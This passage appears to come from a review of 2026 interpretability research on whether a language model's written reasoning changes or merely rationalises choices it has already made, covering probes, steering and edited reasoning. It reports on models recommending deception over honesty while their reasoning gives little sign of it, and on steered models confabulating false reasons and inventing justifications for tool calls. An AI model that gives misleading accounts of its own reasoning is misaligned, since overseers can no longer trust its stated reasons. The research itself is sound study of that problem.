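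A settled answer can also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy was 5%, yet the answer never changed on 39% of questions. Similarly, *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that when the forced answer was correct, about two-thirds of another reasoning model's thinking came after that answer had settled, compared with 59% when it was wrong.

Of these tasks, choosing a tool is the closest to choosing between described options, and the results suggest that reasoning rarely changes such choices. But many of the tool questions may have had one obviously suitable tool, and none of the tasks used nearly balanced options, where choices change most easily. Datta and colleagues also warn that answers may behave differently in substantially larger models.

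### Forcing an answer and letting the model continue

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) finds that reasoning typically moves from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. The model may decide even before that step, since other results suggest that forcing an answer can date the decision too late.

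In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut a model's reasoning short and compared forcing an answer with letting the model continue freely. Some free continuations reached the correct answer from only the first 10% of the reasoning. In 42% of those cases, forcing an answer at the same point did not produce it. They conclude that the model already had the answer but the forced format couldn't extract it.

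Another explanation is that a model that continues freely can still do the reasoning the researcher cut, so it may reach the correct answer without having settled on it at the cut. With the job offers, a model that has listed only pay might go on to mention the permanent contract in every continuation and choose B every time. Its choice would be predictable after the first item, but mentioning the contract could still be what leads it to choose B. Researchers could usefully both force an answer and let the model continue at each cut, because the first tests what the model would choose with the text so far and the second tests how much the choice still varies.

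Researchers also need to make sure that the model stops reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models continue to reason in the answer itself when their thinking ends very early, but GPT-OSS-20B consistently gave only an answer when told to. Supplying the opening words of the answer, as Datta and colleagues did, prevents most of this continued reasoning.

### Choices between honesty and money

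Nearly all the tasks so far have correct answers. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) used moral dilemmas and forced an answer after each sentence of reasoning. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise. The model recommends either telling the truth or accepting the praise.

Across open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, reasoning first generally made honest recommendations more likely. To see how this happened, Yuan and colleagues selected cases in which the direct and reasoned answers differed, then cut the reasoning short at different points and forced an answer. The forced answer stayed honest for longer stretches than it stayed deceptive. It settled earlier when the final answer was honest, and went back and forth more when the reasoning ended in deception.

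The reasoning often gave little sign that a deceptive recommendation would follow. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read reasoning by Gemma 3 27B with any statement of the decision cut off, and predicted what Gemma would recommend. It was right about 97% of the time when Gemma recommended honesty, but only 53% of the time when Gemma recommended deception. The reasoning was still somewhat informative, because Gemini predicted deception in only about 3% of the honest cases.

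Yuan and colleagues observe that the reasoning often reads like a balanced overview of the pros and cons of both options. A list of considerations usually has that form too. If the model chooses B after such a list, the early-answering test may show the answer changing at some item even though that item isn't a reason for B, since the next sentence might have changed the answer back.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) applies longer cuts to eight scenes involving a conflict of values, such as one between a dog and a camera. Qwen3.5-9B gave priority to the dog or its equivalent in 13 of 32 runs with its complete reasoning, 8 with only the first 256 tokens, 9 with 128, and 13 with 64. Differences of four or five runs could well be noise. But the 64-token cut alone would have shown no overall effect, so it is worth cutting at several points.

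### Reading the curve for a required list

If a list-first prompt produces the same forced answer before the first item and after each one, the items probably didn't affect the choice. If the answer changes after the third item and stays changed, that item probably caused the change. Both conclusions are uncertain for several reasons.

When a model is forced to answer a list-first prompt before it lists anything, the instruction to list considerations is still in the conversation, so its answer isn't equivalent to a choice-only answer. Yuan and colleagues found that being asked to reason could lead a model to the honest option before it had written any reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, however, treat an empty chain of thought as equivalent to no chain of thought.

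A researcher can separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the lists by adding a condition that asks only for a choice. In the job-offer example, suppose the model picks A 70% of the time in that condition, 60% when forced to answer at the start of the list-first prompt, and 44% after complete lists. The instruction then accounts for 10 of the 26 points and the lists for the other 16. If the forced share had been 44% at the start and stayed there, the curve would have been flat despite a 26-point elicitation effect.

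A cut-off list is also unusual text, because a model told to list four considerations rarely has to choose after two. It might respond as if nothing else matters. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, cutting off even a neutral restatement made OLMo slightly more likely to break the norm. Yuan and colleagues found that rewording the question, repeating the run or adding noise inside the model all overturned deceptive answers more often than honest ones. A cut could similarly push a model back towards its usual answer, whatever the missing items were. Researchers could check for this by cutting irrelevant lists at the same points and seeing whether the choice changes as much.

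The item at which the answer changes depends on the order of the list. Suppose the log-odds of A start at 2.5 and each of four considerations lowers them by 1. They are 0.5 after two items and −0.5 after three, so the answer changes at the third item, whichever consideration that is, even though all four contribute equally. To measure each consideration's influence fairly, a researcher can present the same items in different orders and average the change in log-odds that follows each one. The average over all 24 possible orders is called the Shapley value. Shuffling creates orders the model didn't write, so this method suits separate considerations better than a connected argument.

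A stable answer may also mean that each item separately supports it. If the first item leads the model to choose B and the next three also favour B, the curve is flat after the first item and the last three appear to have no effect, even though any one of them might have been enough on its own. Giving the model each item alone would reveal this, but cutting items from the end would not.

Finally, the answer can stay the same while the reason for it changes. A model might pick offer A at the start because A comes first on the page, and still pick it after the list because A pays more. The forced answers would be identical, but after the list, equalising the pay would change the choice and swapping the order would not. To detect this, a researcher would have to vary the offers and estimate the decision weights at each cut.

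## Answers that can be read from the model before it writes its reasons

Cutting a list short makes a model answer at a point where it would normally keep writing. A researcher can instead let it finish the list and examine what it had computed before the first item. A language model represents each token as a long row of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in each layer. If the activations just before the list differ between cases that end in offer A and cases that end in offer B, the choice is at least partly predictable before the model writes any considerations.

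### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that makes this prediction. To build one for the job offers, a researcher would run the list-first prompt on several hundred pairs, recording the activations at the last token before the list and the choice that followed it. In one common version, the researcher averages the activations over the cases that ended in A, does the same for B, and subtracts:

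$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_A - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B$$

The result, $\mathbf{w}$, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The more closely a new pair's activations point in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts A.

A successful probe shows only a correlation. Steering tests whether the direction can affect the choice. While the model writes, the researcher replaces its activations $\mathbf{x}$ with

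$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}$$

where a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards A and a negative one towards B. If the choice flips, the direction has some causal influence on it.

### Yes-or-no questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used both methods on five small open models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from given facts. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probes used the activations at the final colon.

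In a separate test, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers for each model and task. They replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or with a version edited to support the wrong answer, and had the model answer again. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models.

| Task | Probe score (AUC) | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
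|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer "yes" than to a random one it will answer "no". It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. If the scores for each answer follow bell curves of equal width and the two answers are equally common, a probe with an AUC of 0.9 is right about 82% of the time, not 90%.

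For questions about anachronisms and social acceptability, the final answer could be read almost perfectly from the model at the colon before the reasoning, and removing the reasoning rarely changed it. Much of that reasoning was probably post-hoc. Yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, so an answer that is present before the reasoning starts can still change if the text argues against it.

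The ellipsis test is a poor substitute for asking for the answer alone. On sport questions, it changed 52% of the answers that Gemma 2 9B had got right. But Gemma's accuracy was 89.0% with reasoning and 77.8% when the prompt asked only for the answer, so at most a quarter of its correct answers can have changed between those two conditions. For Qwen 2.5 3B on logic questions, the ellipsis test underestimated the change. It changed none of the model's 50 answers, but accuracy fell from 83.2% with reasoning to 72.4% without it, so at least 13% of its correct answers changed. Only the ellipsis prompt contained worked examples with reasoning.

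### What the models wrote after steering

Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the wrong answer on questions the models had answered correctly. In a conference abstract on this work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, they report flips in over 50% of cases, but in the full paper they say only that steering often flipped answers. A 50% flip rate means little on its own, because a model too disrupted to reason would guess and flip half of its yes-or-no answers. A more informative comparison is with equally large pushes in random directions, which flipped fewer answers than the probe's direction in every case. The gap was widest in the two largest models.

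When steering flipped a model's answer, its written reasons often changed to fit the new answer. In one example, a model steered towards "yes" falsely wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a statement about him plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the model stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

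When the written reasoning doesn't entail the final answer, they take this as evidence that the early answer can influence the final one without going through the reasoning. However, they added the steering direction at every token the model wrote, including the answer, so steering may have just pushed the model towards a different final word. They acknowledge this and suggest that a better test would stop steering before the answer.

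The flipped reasoning often fit both categories at once. Cox and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to classify the responses, and had it classify a random 200 of them a second time to check its consistency. In the first round, 108 of those 200 contained both false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow, while 47 were confabulation only and 40 were non-entailment only. Some models clearly produced arguments for the steered answer, but in many responses the steering seems to have damaged the reasoning more generally.

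### Tool calls and multiple-choice questions

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how a reasoning model decides whether to call a tool. The model receives a request and a set of tools, such as a weather service, and either calls one or doesn't, without writing a yes or no. Probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B predicted this decision before the first token of thinking, with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. The predictions got worse early in the thinking but were almost perfect by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

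The researchers computed a steering direction from the model's activations before it did any thinking, then added that direction while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. Each cell in the table shows how many of 100 decisions flipped at the highest steering strength.

| Model | Benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
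| Qwen3-4B, not thinking | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, not thinking | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering the model flipped 7% to 79% of its answers, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, so the effect was not just general disruption.

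Qwen3 was easier to steer when it was thinking. If its thinking had no effect on a decision it had already made, thinking should have made little difference to how easily it was steered. The effect of steering may have built up through the text, with each slightly biased sentence making the next more biased. A response with thinking is also longer, so steering was applied at more tokens.

When steering induced a tool call, the model often invented a reason for it. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3 normally answered that it couldn't. After steering, it treated the volume control as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Two other models classified the changes in reasoning. For Qwen3 on When2Call, their classifications agreed in 58 cases where steering had induced a call. In 53 of these, both classified the reasoning as inventing facts,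 settings or intentions to support the call.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, from a 2026 machine-learning conference, finds such a signal even earlier in the prompt. In models from three families, the activations at the end of each option encoded how correct that option seemed. Steering these activations made the models write reasoning that supported the option the researchers had chosen. Post-hoc reasoning was less common for questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

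Probing a model's activations before it reads the instruction could be useful for studying the effect of lists. A language model computes activations from left to right, so if a researcher puts "list your considerations" or "reply with only a letter" at the very end of the prompt, after the job offers, the activations before the instruction are the same in both conditions. A probe on those activations measures a leaning that the instruction hasn't affected.

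### Strong and weak leanings

Whether a list can change a choice should depend on how strongly the model leans before writing it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this without a probe. They had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions directly, and calculated the probability $P_i$ that the model gave to each of the $n$ options. They treated these probabilities as the model's initial belief, and measured its strength by the normalised entropy:

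$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \ln P_i$$

An entropy of 1 means all options are equally likely, and 0 means the model is certain. If the model gives job A a probability of 70%, the entropy is 0.88, and at 95% it is 0.29.

Wan and colleagues focused on Mistral 7B and common-sense questions. When the model's initial belief was strong, its answer tended to stay the same after reasoning, whether it was right or wrong. When the belief was weak, answers changed more often, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Strong beliefs also went with shorter reasoning that mostly explained the favoured answer and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. Wan and colleagues report similar patterns in other settings.

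They call this confirmation bias, but strong beliefs can be stable without any bias. In the earlier example, a list lowered the log-odds of job A by 1.1 and its share from 70% to 44%. If A had started at 95%, a list with the same effect on the log-odds would have lowered its share only to 86%. The differences in what the models wrote are better evidence of bias, because they suggest that a model's leaning affected which reasons it gave.

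In another experiment, Wan and colleagues had one model read reasoning written by another. They used only questions where that reasoning supported a different answer from the one the reading model gave directly. The table shows how often the reading model switched to the supported answer.

| Questions | Reading model | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | OLMo2 7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
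| Common sense | Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social situations | OLMo2 7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Social situations | Mistral 7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

Wan and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of answers changed even when the initial belief was strong. For elicitation effects, this is more striking than the result they emphasise, which is how often the models failed to follow the reasoning. Chen, Hu and colleagues also exchanged reasoning between models in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and attributed 99% of the variance in final accuracy to the content of the reasoning.

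These results, together with the misleading reasoning about anachronisms, suggest that a model's own list often leaves a firm choice unchanged because the list rarely includes reasons against it. A prompt that specifies the considerations could have a larger effect. For example, if the model leans towards the better-paid job and would have written mostly about pay, telling it to cover job security as well makes it write about something it might otherwise have left out.

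### A readable answer and an unchanged choice

Even if a probe can predict the final choice before the model writes its list, the list may still have changed that choice. Suppose a model always picks the better-paid job when it answers directly and the permanent job when it writes a list first. The list then changes the choice in every pair where the better-paid job is temporary and the other is permanent. But a probe trained on the list-first choices could still predict all of them, because it only has to detect which job is permanent, and that information is in the prompt.

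Something like this may have happened in the experiments of Cox and colleagues. On logic questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6% when it reasoned, so its direct and reasoned answers agreed on at most 76% of questions. The probe's AUC of 0.878 corresponds to about 80% accuracy under the same assumptions, so the probe seems to have predicted the reasoned answers at least as well as the model's direct answers did.

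For this reason, researchers should measure the leaning by training the probe on choice-only answers and then applying it before the model writes its list. Suppose the probe's predictions match 80% of the list-first choices. In the other 20%, the list may have changed the choice, but some of these mismatches will be probe errors. The probe's error rate on choice-only answers it wasn't trained on gives a rough estimate of how many.

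A probe also needs to be compared with a prediction from the prompt's text alone. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene or hold back. A probe on the activations before reasoning had an AUC of 0.664, and a classifier that used only the input text had an AUC of 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error. The decision became clearly readable only near the end of the reasoning.

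Other recent results confirm that a model's answer can't always be read early. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), a detector for unnecessary tool calls by Qwen3-4B scored 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the thinking, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the same model's tool calls in advance, so the general tendency to call a tool may be readable earlier than a particular mistake. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe at the prompt could not find the final answer to an artificial reasoning task better than chance. That paper also distinguishes the final answer from the option the model is about to mention, because a probe in the middle of a list might detect only the next name.

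Results for reasoning models are also mixed. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, and the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms. Even there, steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model trained for forecasting by forcing it to answer at once. On 67% of test questions, and on 56% to 64% of questions in two other sets, the immediate answer matched the one the model usually gave after reasoning. The paper describes the answer as mostly settled in advance, but the two answers differed on 33% to 44% of questions, depending on the set.

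If a model would make the same choice with or without the list, the list hasn't distorted the choice, though it may still misreport the reasons. It can also report them accurately, as when a model settles on job A for its pay and then says so. Lanham and colleagues likewise write that reasoning can be post-hoc and still faithful. A researcher who wants to know how much pay counts has to consider whether the list is accurate, but one who only wants to predict choices doesn't.

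### When an edit changes how the model uses its reasoning

Steering and edited reasoning both put a model in an unusual situation, which may change how it works. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, tested this using sums of two three-digit numbers. GPT-OSS-20B solves 111 + 435 by adding 400, then 30, then 5, and writing each subtotal. The researchers made 256 such chains in a standard format, changed a digit in one step, and checked whether the next number the model wrote reflected the change.

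It did so in 39.3% of cases on average across the steps. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from the line above, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original sum. A researcher could easily conclude that the model mostly ignores its written steps.

But when Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an edit, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 chains they read by hand. In others, it added an unnecessary step that made the wrong number fit, or gave the right sum without comment.

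Kang and colleagues then tested whether detecting an edit changes how the model uses the text. A model's attention pattern determines how much it draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. They recorded these patterns on 20 other sums without edits and forced the model to use them on the edited chains. As a control, they did the same with patterns recorded on edited chains. The table gives the results for the second addition, where the effect was especially clear.

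| Attention pattern | Next number reflected the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from other edited chains | 14.7% |
| Copied from chains without edits | 73.3% |

The control shows that copying an attention pattern doesn't by itself make the model follow the edit. Most likely, the model normally relies on the written step but shifts its attention elsewhere when the step looks wrong. The researchers edited the step to measure how much the model depends on it, but the edit reduced that dependence. Forcing the attention pattern is also an intervention, so 73.3% may not be how much the model relies on the step in ordinary use.

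Tests that edit the last line of a completed chain of reasoning can also understate how much the earlier steps matter. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that models work towards an answer step by step while they write, but when they are given a completed chain, they tend to go by whatever answer it states.

In a list about job offers, the effect of an edit probably depends on what is changed. If a researcher changes "offer B is permanent" to "offer B is temporary", the model can check the statement against the prompt and disregard it, much as it did with the wrong subtotals. If the researcher instead changes "security matters most to me" to "pay matters most to me", nothing in the prompt contradicts the edit. So if the model's choice changes little after the first edit, that is weak evidence that the list has no influence.
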